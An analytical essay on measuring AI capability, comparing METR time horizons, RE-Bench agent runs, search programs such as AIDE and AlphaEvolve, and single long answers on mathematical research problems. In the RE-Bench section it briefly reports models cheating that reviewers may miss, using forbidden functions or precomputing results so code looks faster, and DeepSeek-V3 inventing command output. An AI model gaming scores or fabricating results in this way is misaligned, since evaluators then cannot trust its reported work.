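METR's six runs per task provide less information than six independent tests would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that an agent would get the same result in all its runs on about 60% of tasks if METR's curve were correct and the runs were independent. The actual figure was 83%. Much of whether a particular agent can do a task depends on factors other than the task's length.

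Such correlations are one of five possible sources of bias that Zhao lists for conclusions from METR's repeated runs. The others are errors in the human times, the choice of how many runs to make, the removal of tasks because of their results, and the mix of tasks. The two versions of METR's suite share 155 tasks, so they are not independent checks on each other.

### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

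Nguyen and Fithian's main objection, from October 2026, concerns the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f that all the agents share:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t))

They fitted f to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so for an AI system, a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. On all 12 measures they used, the curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did.

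The improvement needed to multiply a horizon by a given factor therefore depends on the starting horizon. Going from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction hardly changes the curves of the strongest agents, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. It matters most for systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the range in which a bounded answer falls, based on the token counts.

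Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon as an agent, and its success with bounded answers crosses 50% somewhere on the flat stretch. A slight change in the prompt or the sample of tasks could move the crossing point from 30 minutes to 2 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons would then rise from 10 to 150, even though the model's chance of success on most tasks barely changed. The 38-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is just above this stretch, so a slightly larger loss in success could have reduced the estimate to a few minutes.

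A direct experiment could avoid the problem by having the same model answer once and work in a loop, then comparing the success rates at each task length. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives every AI system an ability score, α, which does not have to be converted into minutes. Researchers could estimate one score for the model as an agent and another for its bounded answers. The difference between the scores would not depend on where either curve crosses 50%.

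## RE-Bench and other machine-learning research tasks

The seven RE-Bench problems are among the longest in METR's task suite, each taking an expert about eight hours. They also have no natural end, unlike a bug fix, which either passes its tests or fails them. For example, someone can nearly always make a training script a little faster, so a system has to decide what to try next, whether a gain is real and when to stop.

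### Scores, experts and time limits

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. They worked on nearly the same computer set-up as the agents and could ask AI models for help. They averaged 0.64 after eight hours, on a scale where 1 is the score of a reference solution that took an expert much longer to build.

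On most RE-Bench problems, unlike on SWE-bench, an agent can check its score as it works and look up its earlier scores. However, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes misread its score log because it made mistakes comparing decimal numbers.

METR gives agents and people the same number of hours, but they can do different amounts of work in that time. An agent can write a program in seconds that would take a person an hour, while both wait equally long for a training run to finish. METR also warns that its results depend on how fast the model's provider generates text, since an agent can take fewer actions when the server is slower.

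### Splitting eight hours into attempts

For DeepSeek-V3, METR split each time budget into 30-minute runs and took the best score, so a one-hour budget was scored as the better of two runs and a two-hour budget as the best of four. This method, called "best-of-k", is similar to pass@k but is used for tasks with a continuous score.

Whether short attempts are better depends on how much a run improves with time and how much scores vary by chance between runs. The formula for the best of N attempts, which explained the results for teams of agents, also applies here. The table uses invented scores for an agent that averages 0.10 after half an hour, 0.25 after two hours and 0.40 after eight. The last two columns assume different standard deviations of scores between runs.

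| How the eight hours are split | Average of one attempt | Expected best, deviation of 0.2 | Expected best, deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts of 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 4 attempts of 2 hours | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 1 attempt of 8 hours | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Restarting gives the better result with the larger deviation, even though a single long run is four times as good as a single short one, but the long run does better with the smaller deviation. An erratic agent can therefore look better under best-of-k than a steady one with the same average.

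On RE-Bench, the scoring program can usually pick the best of k attempts, so a user could actually obtain a best-of-k score, unlike a pass@k score on SWE-bench. The exception is the problem in which a system uses small experiments to predict good settings for a large one. METR left this problem out of the DeepSeek-V3 test because models often did well by guessing numbers that happened to work, and taking the best of many guesses would have rewarded that luck.

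METR treated people the same way for budgets longer than eight hours, estimating a 16-hour score from the better of two experts' attempts and a 32-hour score from the best of four. This probably underestimates what one person could do in 32 hours, because each expert starts from scratch. METR had also asked people to aim for both a good score within two hours and the best possible score by the end, and it suspects that having both goals lowered their scores at both points.

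### From the 24th percentile to a 97% pass rate

With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. Claude 3 Opus did similarly, and o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead. More attempts helped DeepSeek-V3, but it needed 16 hours, or 32 short runs, to match o1's result with one. METR chose the scaffold and the length of each attempt separately for different models, which may explain part of these gaps.

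Newer scores are available only as passes and failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles them from the agent runs that METR published with its time horizons. In early 2025 METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a pass, but planned to set a separate threshold for each task. The experts' average score was 0.64. The table compares these pass rates with the success rates that METR's curve would predict on eight-hour tasks, given each model's horizon and a slope of 0.6.

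| Model | Pass rate on RE-Bench | Predicted for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 21% |
| o3 | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 59% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than expected for problems of this length, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better. Even a time horizon of 66 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, would predict a pass rate of only 86%, so uncertainty about the horizon does not explain that model's result.

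Newer models may be better at using a score they can check at will, which would make RE-Bench easier for them than other work of the same length. But later models may have seen discussions of the benchmark in training, since METR published it in 2024. Cheating that METR's reviewers missed could also have raised some scores. METR has caught models using functions that a task forbids, or saving results in advance so that their code appears to run faster.

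A benchmark that one model passes 97% of the time cannot be used to rank later models. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Strong results on that task were a main reason METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check.

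### What a bounded answer could score

METR says it designed its tasks so that nobody could answer them in "one-shot", but a model might still make some progress with a single answer. A reply that leaves the starting code unchanged scores 0. To score higher in a single answer, the model has to propose changes that work the first time, without knowing how much each one helps.

A model working without repeated steps probably has its best chance on the prediction problem that METR left out. If it knows what settings people have used for similar systems, it could guess good ones without running the small experiments. A high score there would be weak evidence of how well it would do on the other six problems.

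For those tasks, a rough calculation shows what the model would lose without repeated steps. Suppose a script takes 200 seconds to run and the model can think of ten changes. Each change has a 10% chance of crashing the script. Of the changes that run, 70% save ten seconds and 30% add ten seconds. The effects are additive, and if the new script crashes, the developer keeps the old one.

| What anyone learns before the final version | What the final version contains | Expected saving |
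|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All ten changes, if none of them crashes | 14 seconds |
| Which changes crash the script | The nine or so that run | 36 seconds |
| How long the script takes after each change | The six or so that help | 63 seconds |

The bounded answer in the top row achieves 78% less than full feedback could. Most of the shortfall comes from crashes, since the script runs with all ten changes only 35% of the time. Proposing fewer changes would not solve the problem. With five, the script would run 59% of the time, but the expected saving would be only 12 seconds.

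If a better model never wrote a change that crashes, its bounded answer would save 40 seconds and its loop would save 70, so the loss would fall from 78% to 43%. The rest of the loss would remain until the model could also predict which changes will help. The improvement in avoiding crashes has already happened on SWE-GPU-Bench, where all the newest models' single answers compiled. Predicting speed is harder because speed depends on the hardware, the size of the data and how the changes interact.

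The quality of the ten ideas in this example limits how well the loop can work. In the SWE-Opt experiments, models rarely had a measurable effect on speed even when they could time their code.

### Search programs that ask for one program at a time

Getting from 14 seconds to 63 requires running the code, but the model doesn't have to be what runs it. In a system called AIDE, a fixed program does this. OpenAI used AIDE in 2024 on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The program first prompts the model for several complete solutions and runs each of them. It then uses a set rule to pick either a script that crashed or the best one so far. It sends the model that script and its output, prompts it for a repaired or improved version, runs the new version and records the score. It repeats this until time runs out, then submits the script with the best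 score.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies a similar method to mathematics and computer engineering. The program keeps a large store of candidate solutions with their scores. In each call, it shows a few of them to a Gemini model and asks for changes to one. An evaluation program runs and scores the result, and AlphaEvolve adds promising candidates to the store for use in later calls. It found a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

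Each call in these systems is a bounded answer. The model controls only the text of the next program, which is little more than it controls in Agentless. It doesn't choose which candidate to work on, when to run something or when to stop. But unlike the model in Agentless, it sees how earlier programs performed and can build on them. Building on earlier programs helped AlphaEvolve, which made less progress when Google DeepMind ran a version that always went back to the original program.

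Taking control away from a model can even improve its results. METR tried DeepSeek-V3 on RE-Bench in both AIDE and Triframe, METR's own agent loop, and chose AIDE because its early results were better. On its general tasks, METR used Triframe after the model had performed poorly in a simpler loop. DeepSeek-V3 programmed well but performed poorly as an agent. It repeated the same failing action many times, invented output for commands that had printed nothing and behaved like a chatbot. A search program such as AIDE prevents some of this because it controls the next step and always returns to a working script. GPT-4o also won more medals on MLE-bench in AIDE than in the two agent loops OpenAI tried that gave the model more freedom.

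These results come from models with little training in loops. Pipelines for bug fixing lost their lead once models had more of that training, and AIDE might too. AIDE also has limits that would hold back a stronger model. A free agent can run a two-minute test on a tenth of the data before a full training run, but in AIDE the model can do this only by writing the test into its next complete script. Neither system works without a program that scores every candidate quickly and reliably.

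Comparing a bounded answer with an agent loop combines the effect of execution feedback with the effect of letting the model choose its own actions. A developer can provide the feedback without giving the model that freedom, as long as the task has a score. On this kind of machine-learning research, most of an agent's gain over a single answer may come from the feedback rather than the freedom to act.

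### Replicating papers

Much research work has no such score. In PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a grading model checks the results against a long list of requirements. OpenAI compared a basic agent, which could stop whenever it judged the task finished, with an iterative agent, which could not stop early and was instructed to take one small step at a time. With the iterative agent, o1 did much better but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Both agents could run code, so the difference came from the instructions and how long each model kept working.

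The comparison with people on PaperBench has a similar problem. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, people with doctorates in machine learning scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long, and the figure is for the best of three people. The essay grants that the agents' shorter time limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours, but it would put a model that keeps improving for days at a disadvantage.

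PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant of the benchmark, leaves out the part that needs a loop. It judges the code an agent wrote without checking whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *ARE-bench* that the developer Qwen reports a score of 93.0% on Code-Dev for its model Qwen3.8-Max. That score does not come from bounded answers. Still, a bounded answer should do far better on Code-Dev than on the full benchmark, because a paper describes most of what the code should do, and mistakes that only a run would expose lower the score less.

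### Runs that last for days

The full NanoGPT Speedrun is a rare example of agents working alone for days. Prime Intellect, which develops open models, used a version in which the agent trains a language model with 124 million parameters and tries to reach a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a well-tuned script that needed 3,290 steps. The latest claimed record was 2,600 steps, 690 fewer.

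GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 steps in 1.1 days, closing 8.1% of the gap. Kimi K2.7 reached 3,240 in 1.6 days, and GLM 5.3 set no record. Another agent was also at 3,240 steps after 24 hours, but it continued for 3.7 days in total and closed 28.4% of the gap (about 3,094 steps). Its gain grew about in proportion to the time it spent. If that run had ended after a day, it would have looked no better than Kimi K2.7's.

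This is only one run, and longer runs do not always improve results. In the experiments with agent teams, a single agent working on the network-classification task hardly improved between its sixth hour and its twelfth. How much another day helps presumably depends on whether the agent still has ideas worth testing.

A loop's gains also depend on careful measurement. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's stricter check it needed 3,290. That 40-step difference is almost as large as Kimi K2.7's gain of 50. Training results vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck. A loop therefore gains less from each measurement here than in the script example, where every timing was exact.

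Many agents stop long before they run out of time. joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, where an agent has up to ten hours to turn a base model into a useful one. Longer runs tended to score higher, though this may be partly because better agents keep working for longer. If agents stop while they could still improve, published scores understate what they can achieve by working in repeated steps. Comparing those scores with single-answer scores would then underestimate how much performance is lost by limiting a model to one answer.

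Training may also affect which set-ups improve fastest. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that set-up. This fits the evidence that training in loops improves work in loops most. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. A program also runs the model's code and reports back between attempts, so the benchmark does not test single answers.

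### People working with agents

In practice, researchers often work alongside the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. RE-Bench includes a problem of the same description. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active working time each. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

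In an earlier METR study, developers worked on their own tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that the study was probably missing the people who used AI most. Some developers also said that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents to help. Giving everyone an AI model and the same task avoids both problems, but the results cover only that task.

The pilot measures human time, but an agent may keep working while its user is away, so a saving of 3.6 active hours could still involve more computing or a longer wait. A ratio of times can also make a small difference in results look large. If results improve little in the last few hours, a group that is slightly ahead throughout will reach the other group's final result much sooner.

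The pilot also doesn't show how much the loop contributed, because it compared two models rather than two ways of using the same model. Participants could choose between ideas, notice a misleading measurement or tell the model to start again, so the result reflects both the person's work and the model's. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all its RE-Bench runs with no person involved, which suggests that it did not need help to reach a respectable score on this kind of problem. Those runs don't show how much a person could improve its score.

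When a model can only reply, a person can also supply the loop by running each script it proposes and pasting the result into the next prompt. If this takes two minutes of attention per experiment, sixty experiments would use up two of the eight hours. The model would get the same feedback as an agent, so the restriction would take up human time instead of lowering the score. A third group in METR's pilot, with a model that could answer but not act, would have measured that time directly.

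### Comparison with bug fixing

Limiting a model to a single answer probably lowers its performance more on problems like those in RE-Bench than on bug fixes. A bug report usually points to one correct behaviour, and a strong model with the right files can often work out the repair by reading. GPT-6-Astra kept 84% of its successes on SWE-GPU-Bench that way. A faster training script has no single correct form for the model to deduce, and small gains add up over many trials. The long NanoGPT run and AlphaEvolve's dependence on its earlier programs both support this view. All the RE-Bench scores above come from systems that could run code, so the size of the loss is an inference from how the tasks work.

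The difference shrinks when success depends on something that running the code cannot reveal. Lin and colleagues built 75 tasks from researchers' real sessions with agents, and left the old drafts and failed attempts in the project folders. In one task, the agent had to repair a training script that had failed. Two runs got training going again, so both repairs would have seemed fine to an agent that looked only at whether the script ran. But one run passed all 20 checks and the other passed 16, because it had changed how the script handled coordinates and computed part of the error, contrary to the paper the project was following.

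When the checks covered only the requested output and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of the tasks. When the checks also covered earlier decisions and the contents of the project folder, the three models passed between 28.4% and 40.0%. The best of the seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 66.2% of the tasks in full. An agent can look up the earlier decisions and folder contents, but a designer could also put them in the prompt, as a task came with only 41 files on average.

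Designing experiments and carrying them out were both among the three hardest stages for every model in that test. Barring models from taking actions would probably affect the two stages very differently, because a model can write a whole design in a single answer but cannot carry out an experiment in one. Experiment design is also harder to train because designs don't get quick feedback. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning isn't easy to apply because success is too vague or too slow to confirm.

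## Mathematical research done in one long answer

Limiting a model to one long answer should hurt its performance least in mathematics, because a prompt can state an open problem in full and the model needs no hidden file, timing or experiment to solve it. But the evidence is weaker than the benchmark comparisons. Most of it comes from companies reporting individual successes by their own models, and they leave out much of how each result came about.

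### The Olympiad and First Proof

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI system attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants do, without tools or internet access. Scientific American reported that three former medallists graded its proofs and that it solved five problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A Google DeepMind system matched that score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and had received very little training specific to the contest. OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem, which would have helped to show whether each proof was a single answer or the best of many.

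Research problems proved harder in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians released a set of ten called First Proof. The group found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them, as The Sociable reported. OpenAI then tried its internal models, judged at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct, and withdrew its earlier support for a sixth (OpenAI, 2026). Not all of these attempts were single answers, because experts reviewed the outputs and asked the model to expand on some of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The improvement from two to five therefore reflects both stronger models and human help.

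### One prompt can mean many calls

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Even with a single prompt from a person, the program may have called the model many times, and the agent may have been able to run code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI describes Astra, the model family behind an earlier set of results, as built to coordinate multiple agents over long periods.

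The computing figures give a rough idea of whether the work could fit in one answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to 1 million to 20 million tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second would produce about 1.1 million tokens in three hours. The low estimate would therefore fit in a single answer, while the high estimate would need about 19 answers written in parallel.

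Even one million tokens is about 70 times what GPT-6-Astra wrote in an average agent run on SWE-GPU-Bench. The 100,000-token limit used earlier to estimate a time horizon would end such an answer after 17 minutes. The best-known result in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. This result probably took far more than three hours to produce, and OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

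The minimum-spanning-tree problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had a randomized method that takes time proportional to the size of the network, but the best deterministic method was slower by a tiny factor. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, "on a mixture of Ultra and Max effort". The two effort settings suggest at least two runs. The statement describes human intellectual intervention as minimal, but doesn't say how many calls, hours or tools were used.

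Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, from December 2026, is just as hard to classify. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a rule for moving the points of a space) on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles (a separable Hilbert space) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model built an operator that does not. The proof takes five pages (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), but a short proof can follow a long search. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, but not how many calls or hours the model needed.

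In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot", which is the closest any of these cases comes to a bounded answer. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. Claude failed, but improved the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude doubted its finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". If those prompts contained only encouragement and no new facts, a better first prompt might have worked as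 well.

The table lists the details given in the accounts. None gives the number of model calls, although Anthropic has published transcripts of the zeta-function work. Only the Olympiad account rules out tool use. Lean, in the last column, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

| Result | Human part in finding the argument | Time or compute | How people checked it |
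|---|---|---|---|
| Five Olympiad problems, July 2025 | Not stated | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists |
| Unit-distance conjecture, May 2026 | One query | Not stated | Outside mathematicians |
| Ten results from Astra, August 2026 | Not stated | About $2,000 of tokens | Lean |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | A challenge and some encouraging prompts | Not stated | Lean and a shorter note by Anthropic |
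| 372 results, October 2026 | One prompt for most | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average | Lean for 42% |
| Minimum spanning tree, November 2026 | "Minimal" | Not stated | The three authors |
| Invariant subspaces, December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's researchers and Lean |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model first found the arguments for the ten Astra results, people then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model wrote the Lean proofs last. The proof checker could therefore confirm the arguments, but it played no part in finding them.

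### Checking and revising inside the answer

A reasoning model can do in writing much of what an agent does by acting. To prove a statement about all whole numbers, it might work out the first few cases, guess a pattern, draft an argument and reread it. If one step fails, it can go back to the last line that seems correct and continue from there. It uses the text written so far as an agent uses its history of commands and outputs.

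In one long answer, a model can choose each step based on the result of the last, as an agent does, provided it can work out that result itself. It often can for mathematical problems, so a rule that forbids actions but allows a million tokens of reasoning does little to limit its work on them. A developer who wanted to prevent long chains of planning would also have to limit the length of the answer.

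Checking without outside feedback has the same weaknesses in mathematics as in programming. A model that misremembers a theorem may miss the error when it rereads its proof, and a failed attempt earlier in the answer can make later attempts worse.

*LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, tests how far a model can carry this kind of reasoning. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can verify, but solving it takes a network of interdependent steps and tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The leading models can do each step on its own, so failures should come from the length of the reasoning. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. No scores for later models were found.

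Such low scores need not mean that long reasoning is far out of reach. If unrepaired errors arrive independently, and a problem produces h of them on average, then:

success = e^(−h)

A score of 9.8% corresponds to 2.3 unrepaired errors per problem, and a score of 50% to 0.7. GPT-5.2 would have to cut its errors by 70% to solve half the problems, and by 90% to solve 79%. The real gains would probably be smaller, because this calculation treats all the problems as equally hard, and they surely are not. The formula still shows how a modest improvement in reliability could greatly increase what a model can do in one answer.

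*LongCoT* is also stricter than research in that its problems have a set answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning, while someone looking for a proof can take any route that works and abandon one that becomes too long.

### Systems that generate, check and revise

Google DeepMind's Aletheia checks solutions in separate steps rather than within one long answer. It uses the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think to propose, verify and correct a solution, and repeats these steps until the result seems reliable. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it can also search the web and use outside programs for calculations. The same work credits Aletheia with papers written entirely by AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a paper by Feng and colleagues on how Aletheia tackled the First Proof problems autonomously.

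Web search is Aletheia's clearest advantage over a bounded answer. A proof may depend on a lemma in an obscure paper. Without search, a model that has never read the paper has to prove the lemma again or guess what it says. Searching also helps catch invented references. The value of Aletheia's separate checking is harder to judge, since a model can also check its work within an answer.

To measure the cycle's effect, researchers would have to run one model on the same problems with and without it, and none of the case reports in the table includes that comparison. The nearest controlled results, described earlier, are mixed. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam even without feedback, but asking models to criticise and revise their mathematical answers made little difference.

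A plasma physics project used both approaches. In something close to a single answer, Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the coding agent Claude Code then turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean that software could check. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the first proof served as the complete plan for the formal one, and that Gemini's later advice was useful but not essential. Writing Lean resembles programming because the checker rejects faulty lines and gives the agent error messages to work from.

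*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to produce a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that it contains 17.4 million lines of Lean. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem needed 3,753 lines. Alpöge announced the proof without a conventional paper and said the argument filled more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026).

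At ten tokens a line, the Lean code alone would be 174 million tokens, about 160 times as many as a model could write in one continuous three-hour answer. Alpöge and the models must have written it over many calls, and they almost certainly used the checker's results along the way. A shorter proof may exist, but for now this theorem is a strong example of a result that a single answer of bounded length could not have produced.

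### Verification, experiments and new data

Someone who receives a proof in one answer still has to check whether it is right. First Proof showed that in early 2026 a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its proof was correct. OpenAI withdrew three of its 372 results and repaired 14 within days, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for new mathematics. Understanding a proof takes longer than finding its errors. Aaronson relates in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of the conjectures in OpenAI's release, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help.

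Lean verifies that each step of a proof follows from the last, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. Nobody had done this for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote. Go Check Yourself did it for the invariant subspace problem. The group ran the proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that the operator acts on a Hilbert space. If the statement had allowed any Banach space, a broader class, the result would have been decades old, because Per Enflo and Charles Read published such counterexamples in the 1980s. The group also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof failed, as it should have. Such care matters whoever writes the proof, as two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite answer.

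A bounded answer can't include new experiments or data. Khanna and colleagues could prove that their algorithm takes linear time without running it. But someone would have to measure whether it beats existing programs on a real computer, because that depends on the hardware and the networks people use it on. Success on open problems in mathematics is therefore little evidence of how a bounded answer would do on RE-Bench, where the score is itself a measured result.

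### The failed attempts

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9.3%. By the company's own count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, OpenAI used 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result rather than three. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot see how the other prompts were worded or what most of the attempts looked like.

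Less is known about the ten results from August. Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. The Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) later repeated a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%.

These cases don't include failures, so they can't be used to calculate how much performance a model loses when it is confined to one answer. On a list of problems that a model solved in one answer, the single answer succeeds every time, so the calculated loss is zero whatever an agent could have done. Suppose all 372 results came from single answers, and an agent loop with a proof checker would have solved 15% of the 4,000 problems, or 600. The single answers would then have missed 38% of the possible successes, but this loss would not be visible in the list of 372.
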